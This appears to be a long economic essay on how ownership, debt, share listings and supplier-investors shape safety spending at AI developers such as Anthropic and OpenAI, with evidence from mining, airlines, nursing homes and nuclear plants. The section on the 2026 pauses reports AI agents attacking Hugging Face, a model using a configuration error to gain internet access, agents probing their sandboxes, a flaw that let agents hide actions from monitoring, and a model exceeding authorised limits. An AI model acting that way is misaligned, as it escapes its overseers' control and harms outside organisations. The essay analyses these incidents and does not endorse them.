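The interests of investors and the public conflict only when the safety budget is between $2.30 billion and $4.61 billion. If an owner cuts safety from $2.30 billion to $1.61 billion for private gain, the company becomes about $307 million worse off on average and the expected harm to outsiders rises by $9 billion, so both investors and the public have reason to object. If an owner spends more than $4.61 billion, the extra money costs investors more than it saves everyone put together. In practice, nobody knows exactly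 where these two thresholds lie for a given developer.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the chance of disaster as a known number, but people who run AI companies disagree widely about it. If an owner without private motives believes that p is 1% instead of 10%, the best budget falls from $2.30 billion to zero, a much larger change than any in the table. Trout argues that overconfidence is common among founders of venture-backed startups, so a well-meaning owner may still spend too little.

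The model also leaves out rival developers. Competition can make safety more expensive, because a developer that delays a product for tests may lose customers in addition to paying for the tests. Other developers can also benefit from its safety research without paying for it, and an accident at one company could damage every developer's reputation.

In the model, one person chooses the budget, but many developers have several people or bodies in charge. If seven founders with equal stakes voted directly on a budget, they would choose the one preferred by the founder whose preference is the median, and one very worried founder would make no difference. Real budgets also pass through boards and managers. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers at every level can use some resources for their own ends, so the safety team may not receive the budget the controlling owner chose.

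Finally, some safety work raises revenue, because customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak their data. If each dollar of safety spending brings back 50 cents in sales, an owner with no private motives spends $3.00 billion, the same as the owner with a 10% stake and $10 billion of personal concern. An outsider who saw only the total could not tell the two owners apart.

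## How financial pressure reaches safety decisions

An owner nobody can vote out still has to pay suppliers, keep skilled staff and raise capital. These needs can make it more expensive to hold a model back for testing or to give chips to safety researchers. Most of the figures below concern Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts to investors before it went public.

### Computing contracts and the need for revenue

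The Tech Portal put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so the next year's payments would slightly exceed its revenue.

Anthropic owes much of this money even if demand falls. The Indian Express, relaying a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, wrote that around 80% of Anthropic's commitments are either non-cancelable or payable regardless of how much capacity it uses. The draft gave a total of $518 billion, and other published totals go up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautioned that these totals combine firm contracts and possible spending in different ways, so the 80% figure may not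 apply to the full $895 billion.

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors.

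A safety test that delays a release therefore postpones income while expenses continue. If a two-month delay reduced Anthropic's revenue by 10% during those months, the company would lose about $1.1 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. The 10% is a guess, since customers can keep using the older model while they wait.

Safety researchers also compete with customers for chips. Anthropic has said that customers want more computing power than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. The next dollar might earn less than the average, but using a chip for safety tests could still lose the company more in sales than the chip costs to rent. In the safety-budget model above,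 an owner with no private motives cuts the budget from $2.30 billion to $1.61 billion if every dollar of safety spending also loses the company a dollar of profit elsewhere.

Large fixed payments give a developer a reason to rush a release mainly when they might use up its cash. Anthropic owes the same rent on a data centre whether it releases a model in March or in May, so the rent alone is no reason to prefer March. But a developer that might run out of cash needs revenue immediately, and its owners have little left to lose in a disaster.

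Anthropic is a long way from running out of money. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times, and the private placement brought in another $26 billion. The total of around $237 billion is more than three times what it owes over the next 12 months. The delay would cost $1.1 billion, less than half a percent of that total.

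This cushion would shrink if revenue stopped growing. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would fall short by at least $35 billion a year before salaries, and its $237 billion would last less than seven years. The contracts therefore put pressure on Anthropic to keep growing for years, but don't force it to release any particular model this month.

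### Suppliers who own shares

Several companies that sell chips or cloud capacity to Anthropic also own part of it. In the private placement alongside the listing, Google and Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*. They bought non-voting Class N shares.

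Similar deals came earlier. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari* reported. Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

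The table compares what the main suppliers invested in the placement with what Anthropic has agreed to spend on their products. The spending figures come from the draft and public prospectuses, as The Indian Express and thezvi reported them.

| Supplier | Investment in the placement | Anthropic's spending on its products |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | At least $111.1 billion |
| Amazon | None | $110 billion |
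| Nvidia | $10 billion | Up to $86 billion to rent its chips from two smaller cloud companies |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases linked to Broadcom |

Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) described a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and investors buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, so Broadcom does not have to finance the leases alone. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer.

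A supplier with a small stake in a developer can profit from selling it computing it doesn't need. Google's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $100 billion, which is at least 7% to 9% of the company. If Anthropic spends an extra dollar on Google cloud capacity it doesn't need, and Google makes 30 cents of profit on the sale, Google gains 30 cents as a supplier and loses 7 to 9 cents as a shareholder. Other shareholders also lose money but make no profit on the sale.

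Suppliers don't necessarily want less safety work. Google earns the same rent from a chip whether it is used to train a new product or to test an old one for dangerous abilities. A long pause would hurt suppliers, as would a decision to grow more slowly and buy less. They would also lose a great deal in a disaster that ruined Anthropic, since their stakes in the company and its future orders would disappear.

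It is unclear how much a supplier can do about a decision it dislikes. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), a post from a research training programme, argued that investors' power probably varies by company, by decision and over time. One reader replied that informal power matters more than formal rights. OpenAI is a good example. Altman once told an interviewer that its work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so probably no single supplier has that much leverage over it.

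### Staff who own shares

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days when the staff threatened to leave. The directors had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit, and one of them later said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had assured all the employees that it had jobs for them. It was also central to the talks about Altman's return, although it had no seat on the board.

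The employees had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered writing their own holdings down to zero. Once Altman was back, those deals became possible again. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for its employees to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

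*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses this episode to revise a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They described how a company with a social mission can lose it after going public, a process they called amoral drift. A bidder offers to buy the company, drop the mission and raise profits. Each small shareholder might prefer to keep the mission, but knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so they accept the offer. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the mission themselves.

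OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their boards against this kind of pressure from shareholders. But according to the Harvard chapter, they had given large amounts of equity to "superstakeholders", people who could do more damage than shareholders. An ordinary investor can sell shares, but skilled employees and a main computing supplier can stop the company from working. Employees on a fixed salary would usually prefer a stable employer, while those with equity may favour a risky strategy because they share in its gains.

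The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as speculative, and other motives fit the facts too. Employees may have trusted Altman more than a board that had surprised them. A reader of the 2024 post thought fascination with the technology might have mattered more than capital. Most employees presumably had several reasons, and carrying out their threat to leave would have destroyed the value of their own shares. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the staff acted for the money, or that they would have fought a decision to spend more on safety.

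Anthropic's staff now have even more at stake. On the first day of trading, directors, consultants, and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) noted that nobody knows yet how many did. The founders' voting control doesn't answer the Harvard chapter's argument, because employees can still leave. Anthropic's link between employee votes and charitable pledges may help only a little, since donors also want a high share price.

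Staff can also push for more caution. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI resigned publicly and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A developer that wants to hire people who worry about AI has to look reasonably careful, though one resignation puts less pressure on it than 700 threatened ones.

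The Harvard chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals over about three years. This would give employees a financial reason to support a delay. But whoever measures safety would gain power over everyone's pay, and some harms might appear long after the shares had vested. The chapter also considers bonds that become more expensive for the company if it abandons its mission, but says too few investors would probably buy them.

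### What a listed share price adds

Before Anthropic listed, investors repriced it only every few months. Now staff and founders can see the same day how a decision affects their wealth. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, above the offer price of $83, and first closed below that on 24 November. The next day they fell as low as $73.85 and closed at $82.79, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). By that close, a founder with 240 million shares had lost almost $7 billion on paper since the opening trade.

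Concern about insiders selling began on the second day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Lock-up agreements stop existing holders from selling for a set period. They release another 303 million shares each on 15 December and 5 January, a further 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February, and about 1.7 billion more after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. The founders must keep most of their stock for a year.

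These dates could affect the timing of safety decisions. If Anthropic announced in January that it was delaying a model, the share price would fall just as many employees were allowed to sell. The founders would have less reason to mind, since they can't sell most of their shares until much later. This is only a prediction about incentives, because the company hasn't been public long enough to test it.

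The takeover threat in Hart and Zingales's theory hardly applies to Anthropic, because the founders' special share outvotes public investors. A low share price could still make it harder to keep staff or raise more money.

OpenAI has decided to wait before going public. In a September interview reported by Ma, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that a 2026 listing would come at "an ill-advised moment" given the safety problems, and that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". After a developer conference, he said that Wall Street's short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*.

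There were also commercial reasons to wait. Ma noted that The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay and that the SpaceX listing was a major consideration. SpaceX shares had jumped and then quickly dropped, and markets were unsettled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in November that the first half of 2026 had been "pretty rough" for its business.

Brockman also said that OpenAI could be ready to list in 2027, after annualised revenue grew 70% in the third quarter (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). A company concerned only with its owners' wealth could have chosen the same dates. Altman's safety explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had passed up a good market for listing, but in 2026 it probably didn't.

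### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics conclude from pressures like these that a cautious developer cannot last. Frontier models require enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can pay for. The critics argue that these funders won't pay if they think the developer might withhold a finished model to protect the public. They would fund a less scrupulous rival instead, and the best researchers would go where the computing power is. On this view, a cautious developer must behave like a profit-maximiser or be replaced by one, so its charter and voluntary safety policy will last only until they become expensive.

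The 2024 post makes a good objection about timing. Competition tends to reward companies that pursue profit, but only on average and over long periods. In the meantime, investors often fail to prevent terrible decisions, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A developer might make only a few decisions about truly dangerous models, and it could make them long before competition drove it out of business.

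Anthropic's public offering also contradicts the claim that funders insist on a company that only maximises profit. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that its founders might make decisions that reduce the value of its shares. The offering still raised $93.5 billion once the banks had bought their extra shares, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

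Perhaps investors didn't expect the mission to cost much. thezvi read the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

Dario Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His argument is plausible for reliability, which customers will pay for. But a bank has little to gain, and so no reason to pay more, when the developer stops a stranger from using the model to design a weapon.

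The claim that only profit-maximisers survive is too strong, if taken literally, for a company with more than $200 billion and founders nobody can outvote. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim that competition makes caution more expensive. The sacrifices developers made for safety in 2026 are better evidence than either argument.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost, and why they happened

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

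OpenAI's own interest could explain this pause. A developer whose agents attack other companies risks losing customers and control of its own systems. Liability could also explain it, since OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Regulators may have contributed too. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It isn't publicly known whether staff pressed for the pause.

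*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's own interruption, in which it halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, having filed a confidential draft prospectus in June. An accident in those months could have spoiled the listing, so even a purely selfish owner had good reason to be careful. Anthropic also warned investors that people might sue it over harm its models cause. The researcher who resigned left in the week after Anthropic published its account, so at least one employee did not think the company had become careful enough.

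OpenAI stopped training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The chips involved were expensive, but OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released.

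Self-interest seems sufficient to explain the September pause, because a model that can reach the internet might leak the company's secrets. The repairs were worth making, since a pilot review earlier in the year by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. We cannot tell from the public record whether fear of lawsuits or regulators, or concern for outsiders, made the pause longer than self-interest required.

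OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, according to a Reuters report on a Wall Street Journal story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). OpenAI lost sales, at least for a while, though it could go on selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But business customers might have rejected the new model, and OpenAI might have had to pay for any damage it caused. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it expected from the new version, so we can't say how large the sacrifice was.

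All four decisions followed evidence that models were exceeding their limits. That threatens the developer as well as the public, so an owner who cared only about profit might have made the same decisions. A long delay over a danger that barely affected the developer, such as a model helping with a weapon that nobody could trace back to it, would be better evidence of concern for outsiders.

The pauses are evidence against a strong version of amoral drift, because staff with valuable equity did not publicly revolt against them in the way OpenAI's employees revolted in 2023. But this is weak evidence, since nobody expected an 11-day pause to make their shares worthless.

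### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Six months before its pause, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

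As the critics would predict, the new policy lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close behind, which is when the old pledge to pause would have cost it the most money. The change also affects what would count as diversion, because after February Anthropic could continue in a close race without breaking its promise.

A safety-minded owner might have made the same change. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the most capable models would come from companies it considers less careful, and the public might be no safer. According to thezvi, Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus, where it says it will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like that of its staff) but will slow the frontier only together with the rest of the industry. But this reasoning also suits an owner who simply wants to keep growing, and we can't tell from the policy's text which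 motive mattered more.

I think the dropped pledge is stronger evidence about competition than the pauses are, because the new condition refers to competitors directly. The pauses are better evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI will accept short interruptions after something goes wrong.

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Unlike the February policy, his promise had no condition about competitors. The difference will matter if Anthropic finds a serious danger in a new model while a rival is about to overtake it.

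## What other industries show about ownership, finance and safety

AI developers have made too few costly safety decisions to analyze statistically. Factories, airlines, nursing homes and nuclear plants have decades of accident records, which economists have used to test whether companies become less safe when money is short or a new owner takes over. Researchers can't assign debt or owners at random, so the better studies use events that changed some companies' finances or ownership for reasons unrelated to safety, and compare those companies with similar ones that weren't affected.

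### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 companies for 2002 to 2009. They suspected that companies cut safety when money is tight because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. About 7,900 workplaces had records from more than one year, so they could compare each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. A workplace with 1,000 employees and the average injury rate would have about 43 injuries a year instead of about 41.

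Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, so the injuries probably didn't cause the debt. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since something else could have changed at the same workplaces. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

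They therefore turned to three events that suddenly gave some companies more or less cash:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2008, credit dried up, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- During the 2000s, large swings in the oil price changed the cash available to companies that owned oil businesses alongside other businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw looked only at the other businesses.

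Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. For a change in cash flow of one standard deviation, the estimated change in injuries was 8.7% for the tax holiday, 11.9% for the credit crisis and 8.4% for oil. The tax holiday changed cash flow by much less than that, so the fall in injuries that Cohn and Wardlaw measured was about 2.4%.

Each test has a flaw. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. Before the credit crisis, injuries at the affected workplaces were already following a different trend from injuries elsewhere. The tax-holiday result was no longer statistically significant in one of two models when the comparison workplaces were limited to the same industry. However, the three events affected different companies at different times, and it would be quite a coincidence if three unrelated flaws all biased the results in the same direction.

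Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below a certain level, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety for ordinary employees gets worse after a breach, and attributed the decline to cost-cutting. Lenders have a reason to prefer cuts because they are owed a fixed sum and gain nothing extra if the company does well later.

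### When production becomes more valuable

More income can make a company safer or less safe, depending on where it comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices. When prices rose, injuries increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules. An hour of training or maintenance can mean an hour without digging, which costs more when metal is expensive. But injuries fell when mines received more cash without digging becoming more profitable.

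This is consistent with Cohn and Wardlaw's oil-price test. Because they excluded oil wells, a higher oil price gave the remaining workplaces more cash without making their products more valuable, and injuries there fell. A boom can therefore make safety easier to afford, but it can also make each interruption more expensive. In the mines, the second effect was stronger.

### Profit targets

Managers of listed companies also worry about meeting stock-market analysts' profit forecasts. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined companies that only just met or beat their forecasts, because managers of such companies have often made a special effort to do so. Their sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert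 Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

Caskey and Ozel reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) that the injury rate was about 12% higher at companies that just met their earnings forecasts than at others. The rate was higher than both at companies that missed their forecasts and at those that beat them comfortably. Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut optional spending and where each employee produced more. Caskey and Ozel could not see safety budgets, so they inferred that the spending cuts included training and supervision.

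Companies don't land just above a forecast at random, and an unusually busy year could raise both profits and injuries without any manager aiming at a target. The researchers' case is helped by the fact that the effect was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to take more care when injuries have obvious consequences for the company.

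Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers of these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. Analysts could have both effects, since their questions about accidents may encourage safety in most years, while their forecasts discourage it in years when profits are close to the forecast. But analysts choose which companies to follow, and they may prefer ones that are already well run.

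### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared accidents with the previous year's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

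This estimate was only marginally significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety. The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because these airlines could borrow more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, watched them more closely.

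Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. Airlines that care about safety may report more of their incidents, so a higher count could reflect either more hazardous events or fuller reporting.

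A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that profits differed from the target in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. This resembles what Caskey and Ozel found about forecasts. Rose and Madsen agree that an airline doing very well is relatively safe, but they disagree about an airline whose profits have collapsed. Rose looked for a steady relationship between profits and accidents, and so could have missed a peak in accidents at middling profits.

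### Private equity in nursing homes

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and sell them some years later. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such funds bought US nursing homes. Between 2000 and 2017, they bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes. The study followed 4.2 million patients who had short stays paid for by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

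A simple before-and-after comparison, with other nursing homes as the control group, suggested that a buyout raised deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days by about 2%. But the homes had begun to admit healthier patients after the buyout, which could hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared patients by how far they lived from a nursing home owned by private equity. People tend to choose a nearby nursing home, so those who live close to one owned by private equity are more likely to end up there, whatever their health. With this method, the estimated increase in deaths was 11%.

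Other records help to explain the increase in deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes' official quality ratings fell, and patients became less mobile and reported more pain. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and seem to have maintained quality for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at relatively low risk.

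The homes also paid more in rent, interest and "monitoring fees" to their new owners, with interest up by over 200%. Their reported net income did not change, so the shift in spending was not visible from profits alone.

The study's main weakness is that the funds chose which homes to buy. Care was not already getting worse at those homes before the sale, but the funds might have a different effect on homes they would not have bought. The 11% figure also assumes that living near a private-equity home affects a patient's survival only by making them more likely to go there. The effect varied a lot around the average, and a few patients did slightly better under the new owners. Gupta and colleagues mention a smaller study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality. They also cite work showing that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition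 and reduced it where they did not.

### Private equity in other workplaces

Private equity buyouts, by contrast, reduced workplace injuries. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, tracked 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared these with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Over the four years after a buyout, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% of the pre-buyout rate.

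Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that companies didn't produce this result just by reporting fewer injuries. They also didn't simply get rid of dangerous jobs, since most of the job cuts came at the safer workplaces. In interviews, executives said that the new owners collected more information, monitored every level of the company more closely and concentrated on its main business.

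Injuries fell less in buyouts that used more debt, which matches the earlier finding about leverage. Better management apparently outweighed the effect of the debt in most cases. The owners also benefited, because companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, which is typically the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

These funds also chose their targets and may have looked for badly run companies that were easy to improve. Injuries fell more at companies that had been listed than at those that were already private. Escaping pressure from the stock market might explain the difference, but Cohn and colleagues call this speculative because the two groups differ in many other ways.

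### The sale of US nuclear plants

Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Utilities had been able to pass much of their costs on to customers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares these reactors with those that utilities kept. State laws largely determined which reactors changed hands, and the two groups had similar safety records beforehand. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the transfer better than a study of buyouts in which funds pick their targets.

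Safety improved after the sales. An earlier version of the work, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman 2013), estimated that the transferred reactors had 17% fewer unplanned power changes, 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they rule out even a moderate increase. The reactors also produced more electricity. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner selling at market prices has a strong reason to prevent faults.

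In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The sales probably did not noticeably harm the kinds of safety that regulators measure, but whether they helped is still in dispute.

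### Why new owners had different effects

The table sets out the main differences between the three cases.

| | Nursing homes | Workplaces after buyouts | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Gupta and colleagues | Cohn and colleagues | Hausman; Lei and Tsai |
| Result | 11% more deaths | 11–15% fewer injuries | Fewer unsafe events, or little change |
| Can the people at risk judge safety? | Poorly, and many choose the closest home | Partly, since workers see many hazards | Hardly at all |
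| Who pays the company? | Mostly the government | Mostly ordinary customers | Electricity buyers at market prices |
| What can the regulator do? | Inspect homes and publish ratings, which patients largely ignore | Inspect and fine | Shut the plant |
| Does safety raise output? | Not much, since care takes staff time | Often, through less downtime | Yes, because a safe plant keeps running |

Three studies can't show which of these differences matters most, but comparisons within each study offer hints. In nursing homes, quality fell mainly where Medicare supplied an above-average share of revenue. A government programme was paying and patients had little idea how good the care was, so an owner could spend less on staff without losing much income. Caskey and Ozel similarly found less harm where injuries cost employers more.

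Owners can have a financial reason to care about safety even when their customers can't judge it. A household buying electricity can't tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) wrote that her explanation of owners' incentives relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Owners then have a reason to fix dangers their customers can't see, because a plant that is shut down can't sell electricity. She added that limited liability still leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip some repairs.

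These studies are less informative about the wedge between an owner's votes and share of the profits. A buyout changes the owner, the debt, the managers and the time horizon at once. A private equity firm has nearly complete control of a company while investing mostly other people's money, but the firm's managers also take a share of the gains, which encourages them to raise the sale price. None of the three ownership studies compares owners with the same control but different economic stakes. They support the idea that an owner's private gains and losses affect safety, but they don't test whether a small stake magnifies the effect, as the safety-budget model predicts.

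### Rare disasters and small accidents

Researchers can study workplace injuries because they are common, with about four a year for every 100 employees in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, but disasters are too rare to study the same way. Suppose 50 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, and new owners double that chance. The chance of seeing no meltdown over ten years would drop from about 95% to about 90%. There would most likely be no meltdowns under either set of owners, so researchers could not tell from the record that the risk had doubled.

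Hausman therefore had to assume that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a catastrophe. This is reasonable when disasters start as ordinary malfunctions, because a company that puts off many small repairs will usually have many small failures and occasionally a catastrophic one. In 2005, for example, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve, as Cohn and Wardlaw recount.

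Some dangers from AI may work like this. A developer that tolerates minor cases of agents exceeding their limits is probably more likely to suffer a serious one, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Counting small failures could be useful for this type of risk, but much less so for the risk that a model helps somebody make a weapon, because there might be no small accidents before the first large one.

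### Unmeasured risk and new regulators

US employers covered by federal safety law must keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid, and inspectors can ask to see it. AI developers have no record of comparable length or consistency. Their incident reports also have the problem Rose found with airlines, since the company with the most reports may be the one that looks hardest for incidents. If regulators or customers punish developers for every incident they disclose, an owner can improve the figures by searching less.

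Safety is probably easier to cut when it is poorly measured. Caskey and Ozel thought managers overlook injuries because the costs are "opaque and indirect" while a profit target is close and obvious. The benefits of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities are even harder to see than those of training a forklift driver. Poor measurement also makes the safety improvement after buyouts harder to repeat at AI developers, because part of that improvement seems to have come from owners who collected better information and acted on it.

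The encouraging result from nuclear power is unlikely to carry over to AI unless AI regulators gain similar powers and expertise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long experience of inspecting reactors and can close any it considers unsafe. AI regulators are much newer and have had little time to learn what to inspect. When OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work in 2026, they decided for themselves how long to stop. If no outside body can stop a developer from selling an unsafe model, its owner may want to keep operating as much as a nuclear operator does, but lack the operator's reason to fix faults first.

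### Which findings apply to AI developers

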